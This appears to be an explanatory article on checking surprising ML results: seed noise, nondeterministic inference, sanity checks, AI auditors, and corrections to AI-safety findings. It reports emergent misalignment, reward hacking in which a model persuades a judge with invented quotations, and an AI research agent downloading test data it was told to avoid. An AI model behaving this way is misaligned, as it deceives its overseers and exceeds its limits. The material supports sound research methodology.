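Hochlehnert and colleagues varied only the seeds used to sample answers from trained models. A model that scores well because of a lucky training run will keep that advantage on every retest. Measuring this kind of luck requires training the model again, which takes a lot of compute.

*Why2Speak* (2026) compares rewarding a model for accuracy with rewarding it for faithful reasoning, with three training runs for each. On one measure of the model's behaviour, the seed made more difference than the choice of reward. The runs rewarded for accuracy gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant on its own, so a team that trained only once could have confidently reported an effect in either direction.

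The training seed doesn't always matter this much. *Where and What to Reward?* repeated one of its training runs with a second seed, and scores changed by 4.0 points on one benchmark and by at most 2.1 on the others.

Seeds also matter for AI safety findings. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the effect replicated in GPT-4o, the model in which researchers first found it, but appeared consistently across seeds in only two of 12 open models. A researcher who tested one of the other ten with a single seed could have found the effect or missed it.

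### Why identical settings can give different answers

Fixing the seed, or setting the temperature to 0, doesn't guarantee the same output twice. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

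Such differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature 0, the two runs therefore produced different words, and every later token depended on that word.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the order of additions changes in text generation mostly because of changes in the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. People often attribute the changing order to a GPU's many processors, which may finish in a different order each time. The paper argues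 that this explanation is mostly wrong for text generation, because the same calculation on the same GPU normally gives exactly the same result.

To test this, the company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the company rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were the same. The fix slowed generation from 26 seconds to 42 in a separate speed test.

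Yuan and colleagues measured how rounding affects scores by running models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With weights and calculations in bf16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, one 7-billion-weight reasoning model's AIME 2024 score had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the combinations. With FP32, which keeps about seven digits, the standard deviation was zero. On MATH-500, it was 1.04 points with bf16 and 0.12 with FP32. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because a small difference has more chances to change a token in a long answer.

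FP32 takes about twice the memory and time, so many researchers can't use it for everything. Averaging many runs is another way to reduce the variation. When Yuan and colleagues let the same model pick tokens at random and averaged 64 runs on AIME, its bf16 score varied by only 0.37 points between setups. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two 16-bit formats and found that changing the format can alter the output even on the same hardware.

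Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In the example with evenly spread difficulty, if the questions are true-or-false, a model at temperature 0 always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong if it was below 50%. The standard error of one run is still 9.1 points, but all of it now comes from which questions were chosen, so reruns can't average it away. Lowering the temperature can also hurt performance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that one coding model solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0.

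### Agents and the computers they run on

Small differences can grow more in agent runs, because each step depends on the ones before it. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each of 12 setups. The best and worst scores within a setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation.

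In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole folder and fixed the problem.

An agent also runs programs, so its score depends on the computer it runs them on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than under the strictest setting, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources.

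Giving the agent up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes, and the score changed no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, extra resources made new solutions possible. On one task, some models began by installing large data science packages, which used up the memory under tight limits before the agent had written any code. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

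This can behave more like a design flaw than like noise, which is what Anthropic calls it. If one model always runs on a bigger computer than the other, new seeds will reproduce its advantage. Anthropic recommends distrusting leads of less than 3 points on such benchmarks unless the setups are documented and match.

### What to report

A score should come with the number of seeds and a note on whether they varied the training, the text generation or both. The average should include every run, not just the best ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks such as AIME, but the number needed depends on the size of the gain. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, each model needs about

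2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / gain)²

runs. With the standard deviation of 1.5 points that was typical in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, that is nine runs per agent to detect a gain of 2 points and 36 to detect a gain of 1 point.

Some comparisons need even more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Runs of the same combination typically varied more than the averages of the six combinations did. Comparisons based on three runs each put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Three runs were still useful for getting a better program, since a team could keep the best one that followed the rules.

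A score should also have a confidence interval. If ten runs average 52% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for the average is about 50% to 54%. This interval covers only the variation between seeds on those particular questions. To cover new questions as well, the researcher should average the runs for each question and calculate the standard error from the spread of those averages. The standard error also needs correcting when questions are related. In the reading benchmark DROP, many questions share a passage, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error.

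When two models answer the same questions, researchers should compare them question by question. Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and the other answers 630. If the scores are treated as coming from separate tests, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 2.2 points and could easily be luck. But if the second model alone is right on 60 questions and the first alone is right on 30, the question-by-question comparison gives a standard error of 0.9 points, and luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

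Pairing works best together with averaging, because random variation in the answers makes even similar models disagree. Wang reports that on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, two models have to differ by about 11 points for the result to be significant with one answer per problem and no pairing. Pairing or averaging alone lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

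## Which checks should a surprising result pass before it is believed?

Rerunning an experiment with new random seeds can expose a lucky result, but most bugs recur on every run. Finding them takes other checks, which range from a few minutes of reading to weeks of rewriting code. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, because any of them may reveal the bug and make the slower ones unnecessary.

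### Reading the data

One check is to read some of the raw inputs, outputs and scores, which requires no new code. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter suggests spending an hour or two on this. One of Reiter's students looked at the training data for a shared task, a contest in which research groups work on the same problem, and found that much of it made no sense. Reiter agreed that the contest wasn't worth the student's time.

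In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Karpathy recommends looking at the data just before it enters the model, converted back from numbers into text or pictures. This can expose errors that aren't visible in the original file, such as a later step that cuts each message off after 20 words. He also sorts the examples by features such as size and looks at the extremes, which almost always reveal faults in the data or its preparation.

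A small sample can easily miss a rare fault. If one example in 100 is garbled, someone who reads 50 at random has only about a 40% chance of seeing one. Reading examples also won't reveal that a normal test question is in the training data.

### Testing the training code

A language model with random starting weights should spread its guesses about evenly over its vocabulary, the list of tokens it can write. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so each should get a probability of about 1/50,257, and the loss should start near

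−ln(1/50,257) = ln 50,257 = 10.82

Comparing the starting loss with its expected value takes one training step. An untrained model that guesses evenly among about 50,000 tokens should start at a loss of 10.82. A starting loss of about 11,000 would suggest that the code adds up the losses of 1,000 or so tokens instead of averaging them. A pretrained model should start near its known loss, so this check would also have exposed the swapped weights in gpt-oss-20b. The check can't detect wrong targets in an untrained model, because a model that guesses evenly has the same loss whichever token the code treats as correct.

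The next check is to overfit one batch, which means training on the same few examples until the model has memorized them. The loss should fall to its lowest possible value. That value is usually close to zero, but if one text begins "The cat" and another "The dog", the best possible prediction after "The" is 50% for each, which gives a loss of 0.69 on that token. If the loss stays above its lowest possible value, the weights may not be updating, or the code may be randomly changing which target goes with each input during training. A model can memorize consistently wrong labels as easily as right ones, so passing this check doesn't show that the labels are correct.

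Karpathy also trains a copy of the model with every input set to zero, which should do worse than the real one. If it does equally well, the real model isn't using its inputs, and may only have learned that most messages are complaints.

A related test uses gradients to show which inputs affect which outputs. When a program processes several examples together, changing the second should not affect the output for the first. Code that rearranges the data wrongly can mix data from different examples, and the model will often still train fairly well because it learns to ignore the other examples. The same test can show whether a language model's predictions depend on the very tokens it has to predict. It can't show whether the examples are of good quality.

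### Testing the score

A researcher can test more of the experiment at once by shuffling the labels, so that each input gets the label of another input chosen at random. The inputs then carry no information about the labels, so a model trained on them should score no better than chance on new data. With ten equally common categories, chance is 10%. If 70% of the examples belong to one category, a model can score 70% by always choosing it.

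The shuffling has to come before every other step that uses the labels. In the earlier example of 10,000 irrelevant facts about 100 patients, the researcher chose the best fact before setting aside a test set. Shuffling the labels before that choice would still give a test score of about 69% instead of 50%, which would expose the leak. The leak would go unnoticed if the researcher shuffled only the training labels after the choice, because the score would then fall to 50%.

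Shuffling the labels can't expose a feature that stands in for the answer, such as a drug that only people with the disease take, because it also breaks the link between that feature and the label. Language models need a different standard because they may answer many questions correctly before training. Training on shuffled labels should not raise their scores. The experiments that rewarded Qwen models at random were a test of this kind, and the rise in scores showed that something other than the content of the rewards was responsible.

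Duvenaud recommends several other comparisons that can reveal problems without anyone looking at the code.

| What to try | What it can find |
|---|---|
| A program that guesses at random | Bugs in the scoring code |
| A program that always gives the average or most common answer | Problems that are too easy |
| Copying the label of the most similar training example | Bugs in the split between training and test data |
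| A dataset that is trivial to predict | Major bugs in any method |
| A dataset with no pattern to find | Bugs in the scoring code |
| The same data, shifted and rescaled | Bugs in the model's code |

Copying the answer from the most similar training example works as a check because it is so crude. If this method gets 95% on a hard problem, the training data probably contain near-copies of the test examples.

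A slower check is to reproduce a known baseline by running a published model through the new evaluation code and comparing its score with the published one. If the model's true accuracy is 60%, its score on 1,000 problems should fall between 57% and 63% about 95% of the time. A score of 49% means that the two evaluations differ somehow, such as in the prompt or the answer extraction, though the error may be in the published score. This check misses bugs that affect only the new method and mistakes that the original researchers also made.

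### Testing the explanation

Once the scores look right, the researcher can remove the supposed cause and see whether the effect disappears. Everything else should stay the same, which usually means switching off the new method inside the new script. Comparing the new score with last month's isn't enough, because other things may have changed since then. If the gain remains with the method off, something else produced it. However, this check misses bugs inside the new method, because switching off the method removes them too. The MSN code that sent two searches instead of one would have passed, since switching it off also stopped the double counting.

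One check is to change something in the input that shouldn't affect the result. In a multiple-choice test, a researcher could swap the order of the options. If accuracy falls from 70% to 45%, the model was relying on where the right answer usually appeared. A large change means the result depends on something unexpected, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a bug or a real weakness of the model.

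The check that takes the most work is having someone else reimplement the experiment, ideally from a written description and without seeing the original code. If the two versions agree, a bug in the original code is an unlikely explanation for the result. Reimplementation can also reveal that the description is wrong. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) gives the example of a paper that describes scaling and shifting a model's internal values by two learned amounts. The code first squeezes both amounts into the range from 0 to 1, which the paper doesn't mention, so anyone who followed the paper would build a different model.

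Reimplementation can take weeks, and it can still reproduce a design flaw in the description or a fault in the shared data.

### A twelve-point gain

Suppose a researcher has a model that sorts customer messages into ten equally common categories. In spring, the researcher split 10,000 labelled messages at random into 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing, and the model scored 71%. In autumn, the researcher trains the same model a little further with a lower learning rate, hoping to gain one percentage point, and it scores 83%.

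The researcher reads 50 messages with their labels and predictions and finds nothing wrong. The training code can overfit a batch of four messages. A model trained from scratch on shuffled labels scores 10%, as it should.

The researcher then removes the supposed cause by running the autumn script on the spring model without further training. The model still scores 83%. Since the same model scored 71% in spring, either the test messages or the scoring code must have changed. The autumn scoring code gives 71% on the spring test messages, so the code isn't the problem.

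A comparison of the two lists of test messages reveals the cause. The autumn script split the 10,000 messages again with a new seed, and 1,600 of its 2,000 test messages were ones the model had trained on in spring. The spring model gets 1,376 of those right (86%) and 284 of the other 400 (71%):

(1,376 + 284) / 2,000 = 83%

The researcher goes back to the spring split and repeats the autumn training. The score is 71.5%, a gain that could easily be noise.

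The shuffled-label test didn't expose this leak because it used fresh weights, and the leak was in the old ones. Reimplementation might not have exposed it either, because a colleague told to split the messages at random and continue training the spring model would have made the same mistake.

The decisive check took only minutes, so the order from quickest to slowest is only a guide. When a surprising run differs from a trusted one, it is often faster to start with the differences between them. If there are eight, the researcher can undo four, see whether the gain disappears, and keep halving the remaining candidates. If a single difference is responsible, three runs are enough to identify it.

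### When to stop

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of when to stop adding checks. The 80% rule of thumb corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 in favor of a bug. Suppose each check catches 60% of bugs and never rejects a real result. A bug then has a 40% chance of passing each check, so each pass multiplies the odds of a bug by 0.4.

The last column of the table shows the average number of hours the next check would save. This is the remaining chance of a bug times 0.6 times 80, assuming that building on a false result would waste 80 hours.

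| Checks passed | Odds of a bug | Chance the result is real | Time the next check saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 20% | 38 hours |
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 38% | 30 hours |
| 2 | 0.64 to 1 | 61% | 19 hours |
| 3 | 0.26 to 1 | 80% | 10 hours |
| 4 | 0.10 to 1 | 91% | 4 hours |

Once a result has passed four checks, another two-hour check is still worth running, but a week-long reimplementation isn't. If other people might spend 5,000 hours building on the result, though, a fifth check would save about 280 hours on average, and a reimplementation would be well worth the time.

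In practice, checks also fail some real results. If each check catches 60% of bugs but also fails 20% of real results, passing four checks brings the chance that the result is real to 80%, compared with 91% if real results always passed.

### Checks that share code

The table also assumes that the checks are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose that a quarter of possible bugs are in a scoring script that every check relies on, so no check can find them. Each check catches 80% of the others, so it still catches 60% of all bugs:

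0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

After one pass, the chance that the result is real is 38%, as before. But after four passes, the odds of a bug are

4 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2⁴) = 1.005

so the chance that the result is real is only 50%. More checks of this kind could never raise it any further, because they would never look at the scoring script.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* shows how much repeated checks can overlap in what they miss. An AI model looked for defects in short programs. It flagged 10.7% of the defective programs in one reading and 30.0% in eight. Eight independent readings would have flagged about 60%, but the model tended to miss the same defects each time.

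A second scoring program by someone else may therefore be worth more than five extra tests that all use the first one.

### The cost in speed

According to the advice that accompanies the 80% rule, a long, complex project will almost certainly have a bug that invalidates weeks or months of work. The same advice acknowledges that careful testing slows research down, and leaves the right balance as an open question. Duvenaud similarly writes that standard precautions, such as computing the same thing in different ways, "work but slow you down".

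Some checks take little time once they are automated. If automating the tests of starting loss, one-batch training and shuffled labels takes eight hours, a lab that runs 200 experiments in a year spends 2.4 minutes of setup time on each. Slow checks are harder to justify. A researcher who spent a day checking each of 20 quick experiments would use up a month and learn less than someone who ran 40 and thoroughly checked the one that the next project depends on. No one seems to have measured which balance between running and checking experiments produces the most true findings.

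### AI tools that look for bugs

AI tools could make results easier to check because they can read code and records much faster than people can. In tests in 2025 and 2026, they were useful but unreliable.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych tried 22 models on 92 mismatches between papers and their code in the test mentioned earlier, where the best models found just under half of the real mismatches. The models had particular trouble when the code did something the paper left out. The test excluded ordinary bugs, so its results don't show how many silent bugs the models would find. *Dude* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent works from the paper and another from the code, and reports that this finds significantly more mismatches with fewer false alarms.

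*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* tested an AI auditor on scientific programs. In a single reading, it flagged 61.7% of the faulty programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. If the probability of a bug is 80% beforehand, a flag raises it to 93%, while the absence of a flag lowers it only to 66%. The absence of a flag is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct.

The wording of the request made a large difference to what the auditor flagged. Each program solved one step of a larger problem. When the request began with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs at least once in eight readings, sometimes because they solved only their own step. When the request focused on the step, that share fell to 36.0%, but the share of faulty programs the auditor flagged also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

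The auditor was poor at finding faults spread across many rows of data. It missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which the values to be predicted had been shuffled. It flagged 65 of 140 faulty tables, while an ordinary program that compared each table with its documentation flagged 92. Using both is better than using either alone. Together they flagged 112, because the auditor caught some faults the program couldn't, such as an average atomic radius that was impossible given the range of the radii.

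Errors are much easier to find with an experiment's full records than with its final report alone. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from an AI agent's research, altered 25 to make them false, and asked an AI auditor to find the false ones. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of false claims it found with the share of its flags that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. The auditor scored 0.965 with the full research records and 0.268 with only the final report.

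In another test, eight people had an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had an AI auditor and the research records found 3.50 errors each on average, and the four who had only the paper and the code found 0.25. The groups were small, and the records may have helped as much as the auditor. The planted errors were also misreported results, which are easier to check against records than a bug that produced the results.

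The auditor found one problem that nobody had planted. The research agent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. Queen and colleagues restored a copy of the project from before the download and continued with tighter restrictions.

### A surprising result that survived

Emergent misalignment is a surprising result that has passed many of these checks. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and found that it sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Owain Evans, a member of the team, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that they had described the experiment to a small group of people without revealing the result and asked them to predict it. The group did not expect the team's finding.

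The team removed the supposed cause in two ways. They trained a model on secure code, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* notes that it didn't become misaligned, so training on code alone was not enough to produce the effect. They also kept the insecure code but presented it as educational, which removed most of the effect, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). This suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as the code itself.

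The best-known figure, about 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions that the team chose after seeing that they produced interesting answers. On a fairer set of 48 questions, chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Other teams then repeated the experiment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated new secure and insecure answers to the same coding requests, so differences between the requests couldn't explain the result. They did the same with correct and incorrect advice in eight other areas, including health and car maintenance. They trained each model with three seeds, used a stricter grader and read samples of the answers themselves. Only the models trained on insecure code or incorrect advice became misaligned.

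This replication shared some parts with the original, including GPT-4o and many of the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* used 240 new prompts and found the effect in GPT-4o again, but only a few of the open models showed it consistently. According to Nature Asia, Betley and colleagues also reported it in several models in a 2026 *Nature* paper. The effect is therefore very unlikely to be a bug in one team's code.

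The size and cause of this misalignment are less certain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that the measured rate depends on the questions, the model that grades the answers and the score that counts as misaligned. *Position* (2026), which argues that this kind of research needs stronger evidence, reports misalignment in 5.9% of coherent answers after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, compared with 4.0% in another study that used insecure code. The two experiments differ in other ways, but if harmless data can have a similar effect, malicious data can't be the whole explanation.

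Emergent misalignment looks less mysterious now than it did in 2025. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) kept the content of the training data but changed its format, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code. Format shouldn't matter much if the model simply learns to be malicious, but the change reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. They could also predict fairly well, before the harmful training, which questions would later get the most harmful answers. These were the questions that the original model represented internally in much the same way as the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.73.

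In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. About 40 safe examples were enough to restore good behaviour. Surprisingly, more risky advice then no longer seemed able to make the model misaligned. When they looked at the data more closely, they saw that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, and the model could become misaligned again.

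## Which AI safety findings were revised after errors were found?

Errors have affected several AI safety findings. A paper reporting that a common kind of training teaches models to mislead people is now disputed. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, lowered some of its estimates after finding a mistake in its statistics. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed a setup error that qualifies a striking result it published about hacking.

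### Training a model to please a judge

Companies often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The company uses those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers by how much people would probably like them. The chat model's reinforcement learning then uses these scores as rewards.

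People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. Suppose a model is right half the time, and a judge accepts every right answer and 40% of the wrong ones, which makes 70% of all answers. If the model learns to argue so well that the judge accepts 60% of its wrong answers, the share of all answers accepted rises to 80%, although the model is still right only half the time. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets more reward without doing the task better.

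*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which Jiaxin Wen's team presented at ICLR 2025, reported this pattern with human judges. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Other researchers had deliberately trained models to mislead, but Wen's team said this behaviour had emerged unintentionally from standard training. The paper's importance depends on that claim.

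One of the tasks used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. The model gets a story, a question and two answers, and must choose one and argue for it. Wen's team trained models on this task with two reward models, one made for the task and a general one based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. They also trained models to write programs, rewarding them for passing each program's two easiest tests.

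### Almost always the same letter

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) describe how they came to doubt the paper named in their title. They first took it for a clear demonstration of something many safety researchers already suspected, and they wanted to extend it by using AI judges instead of people. When they ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, as in the paper.

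Oddly, in run after run, the trained model settled on one letter, either A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. A sanity check on a model that Wen's team had released from an earlier stage of training, before the reinforcement learning, found that it chose B 88.5% of the time. Wen's team had not known about this preference.

The accuracy score could not have revealed the problem. If A and B are correct equally often, a model that always answers A scores 50%, the same as one that guesses at random.

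The odd answers led Chandna and colleagues to read the code closely. They found that it cut each story to at most 482 tokens, or a few hundred words. Llama 2, the model in the experiment, could take 4,096 tokens, though even that is too few for many of the stories.

To find out how many questions the model could still answer from the shortened story, they gave GPT-4o both versions of the story, the question and both answers. GPT-4o judged that the shortened story lacked the necessary information in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples, which are kept out of training to check progress. These judgements could be wrong, since a language model made them, but GPT-4o picked the right answer from the full story more than 90% of the time, so it could evidently follow the stories.

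With so much text missing, the model could hardly improve by reading better. If it got every answerable validation question right and guessed on the others, its accuracy would be

0.136 × 100% + 0.864 × 50% = 56.8%

The original model started at about 52%, so perfect reading would have added less than five points.

The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. Suppose the question is why a ship sank, and the story reveals near the end that the captain sank it for the insurance money. An argument that a storm sank the ship, with an invented quotation about the waves, could easily score higher than a clumsy argument for the truth, because the reward model can't check the quotation. The code has removed the end of the story, so the model writing the argument can't find the right answer either. It loses no reward by choosing the same letter every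 time, and it can raise its reward only by making its arguments sound more convincing.

The programming task had a milder version of this issue. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect that this encouraged dense programs, which human judges would find harder to follow, but did not test this.

### Putting the stories back

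Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment, giving both the model and the reward model the full stories. Llama 2 couldn't process texts that long, so they used the newer Llama 3.1 instead. They also changed the prompts, for example by having the model reason before choosing an answer instead of afterwards. This time, reward and accuracy rose together.

Because the researchers had changed several things at once, they reran the experiment with the new model and prompts but with the stories still missing.

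| Stories | Model and prompts | Accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or cut | Original | About 52% before training, 50% after | Yes |
| Complete | New | 49% before, 72% after | No |
| Missing or cut | New | Close to chance after training | No |
| Complete | Original | Not tested | Unknown |

The last two rows show that the new model learned very little without the stories, so the missing text clearly matters for accuracy. But the reward hacking did not return. Unless that was due to chance variation between runs, the missing text was not enough to produce the original result, and the older model or the original prompts must have contributed. Chandna and colleagues nevertheless write in their summary that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing information, which is more than their experiment shows.

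They did not test the new model with the old prompts, so they could not tell which of the two changes mattered. Each run took eight powerful GPUs about three days, and they had little computing time. They argue that the paper looks fragile either way, since a result that disappears with a newer model or a modest change of prompt may not apply to much else. That objection seems fair, but it is different from claiming that a bug caused the result.

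Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow. It requires the reward to rise while accuracy falls, and in the original experiment accuracy fell by only about two points. The definition excludes cases where accuracy stays flat, even though the model would be getting better at getting higher scores from the judge without being right more often.

Some of the 23-point improvement may come from better formatting. The training curve for the repaired setup starts at 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, which suggests that many early responses contained no readable answer. But the final accuracy of 72% is far above the 57% that a model could be expected to reach with the shortened stories, so reading the whole story almost certainly helped.

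The re-test covered only one of the paper's three training setups and used no human judges. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model would probably have to learn to exploit the reward model before it could mislead people. Their argument casts doubt on the findings about people, but only another study with people could show whether those findings are correct.

### Was it a bug?

Wen's team replied that they had limited the information on purpose. Human judges seldom have time to check a long document, so a reward model without the story was meant to imitate them. The team had not told the model to deceive anyone or intended to reward deception. They also pointed out that judges in earlier experiments couldn't read the whole story, and that training software commonly cuts long texts because many companies can't afford to process them in full.

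Chandna and colleagues answer that judges in the earlier experiments had other help. For instance, some could watch two sides debate, and a tool showed them which quotations came from the story. They also object that the paper never mentions the shortened stories or the missing context.

Whether the missing text was a bug depends partly on what Wen's team intended. Their defence is more convincing for the reward model than for the shortened stories, because people do judge answers about documents they haven't read, but an assistant answering questions about a contract can normally read it. The preference for one letter is hard to regard as part of the design, since the team did not know about it.

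The finding is therefore disputed rather than refuted, like the claim that the forecasting bot had superhuman accuracy. It is still some evidence that a model can learn to persuade when neither it nor its judge can check the facts, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues still consider it clear that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from their users' reactions.

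### A penalty in METR's curves

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarizes an AI agent's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is expected to complete half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes an expert two hours.

To estimate the horizon, METR gives the agent about 230 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. The agent attempts each task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones:

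P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β]

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed on 89% of one-hour tasks. If β is 0.5 and the horizon is the same, it should succeed on 74%. The slope also affects the 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed 80% of the time, which is two hours in the first case and 30 minutes in the second. METR therefore cautions that the 80% horizon is not a fully separate measurement.

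METR aims to choose the h and β that make the agent's actual successes and failures most probable. But until 3 March 2026, its code also subtracted a penalty, β², from the quantity it was maximizing. Such penalties are a standard technique, called regularization, that can keep a statistical model from fitting noise in a small sample. Here the penalty made every curve a little too flat, and METR now considers it a mistake.

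A flatter curve makes a strong agent look stronger. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, and METR has few longer tasks, so it has to extend the curve to estimate where success drops to 50%. The curve reaches 50% at 16 hours if its slope, β, is 1 and at 18.7 hours if β is 0.9, so a slope that is 10% too flat raises the estimate by 17%.

For a weak agent, the error is in the opposite direction. If the agent succeeds on only 20% of four-minute tasks, its horizon must be shorter than four minutes, so estimating it requires extending the curve towards shorter tasks. The estimated horizon is 60 seconds with a β of 1 and 51 seconds with a β of 0.9.

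The mistake therefore tended to exaggerate the difference between old and new models. According to METR, the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models. An outside analysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that time horizons double about every 4.3 months if growth is exponential. At that rate, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress, so the corrected estimates still show rapid growth.

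METR explained how the mistake affected the results, but not how anyone noticed it. The mistake would have been hard to spot from the curves, since a slightly flat logistic curve looks much like any other. METR recorded the correction in the public list of updates to its estimates, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also mentions it.

The StrongREJECT paper, which introduced a benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), graded the model's answers for usefulness and found that a previously reported jailbreak was less successful than it had seemed.

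### Choices that matter more than the mistake

After correcting the penalty, METR tried other reasonable ways to calculate the horizons. Several of them changed the results more than the mistake had.

| Change to the calculation | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Remove the mistaken penalty | Up to 20% lower |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Allow for errors in the estimated task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
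| Use a different type of curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leave out tasks that are public | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Draw a different sample of tasks | Often up to twice as high or half as high |

The type of curve matters because a logistic curve predicts almost perfect success on very easy tasks. If an agent has a 12-hour horizon and a β of 1, it should complete 99.9% of one-minute tasks. Real agents sometimes fail at easy tasks, and even a few such failures flatten the whole curve, which gives a strong agent a longer horizon.

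When METR changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success in the data for Opus 4.6, the agent's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The code was doing what METR intended, but a logistic curve doesn't fit this kind of record well. It would still be reasonable to look for a bug after seeing a score fall because the model had done better.

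Outsiders had also criticized the curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the curve. According to the critique, only 14 tasks fell in the ranges that mattered most.

Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, when the public tasks are removed. This could be a sign of leakage, but METR suspects that it mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of AI research tasks in which the agent has to make something run faster or score higher, and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar tasks elsewhere. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and some simple checks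 found no sign that the model had memorized them.

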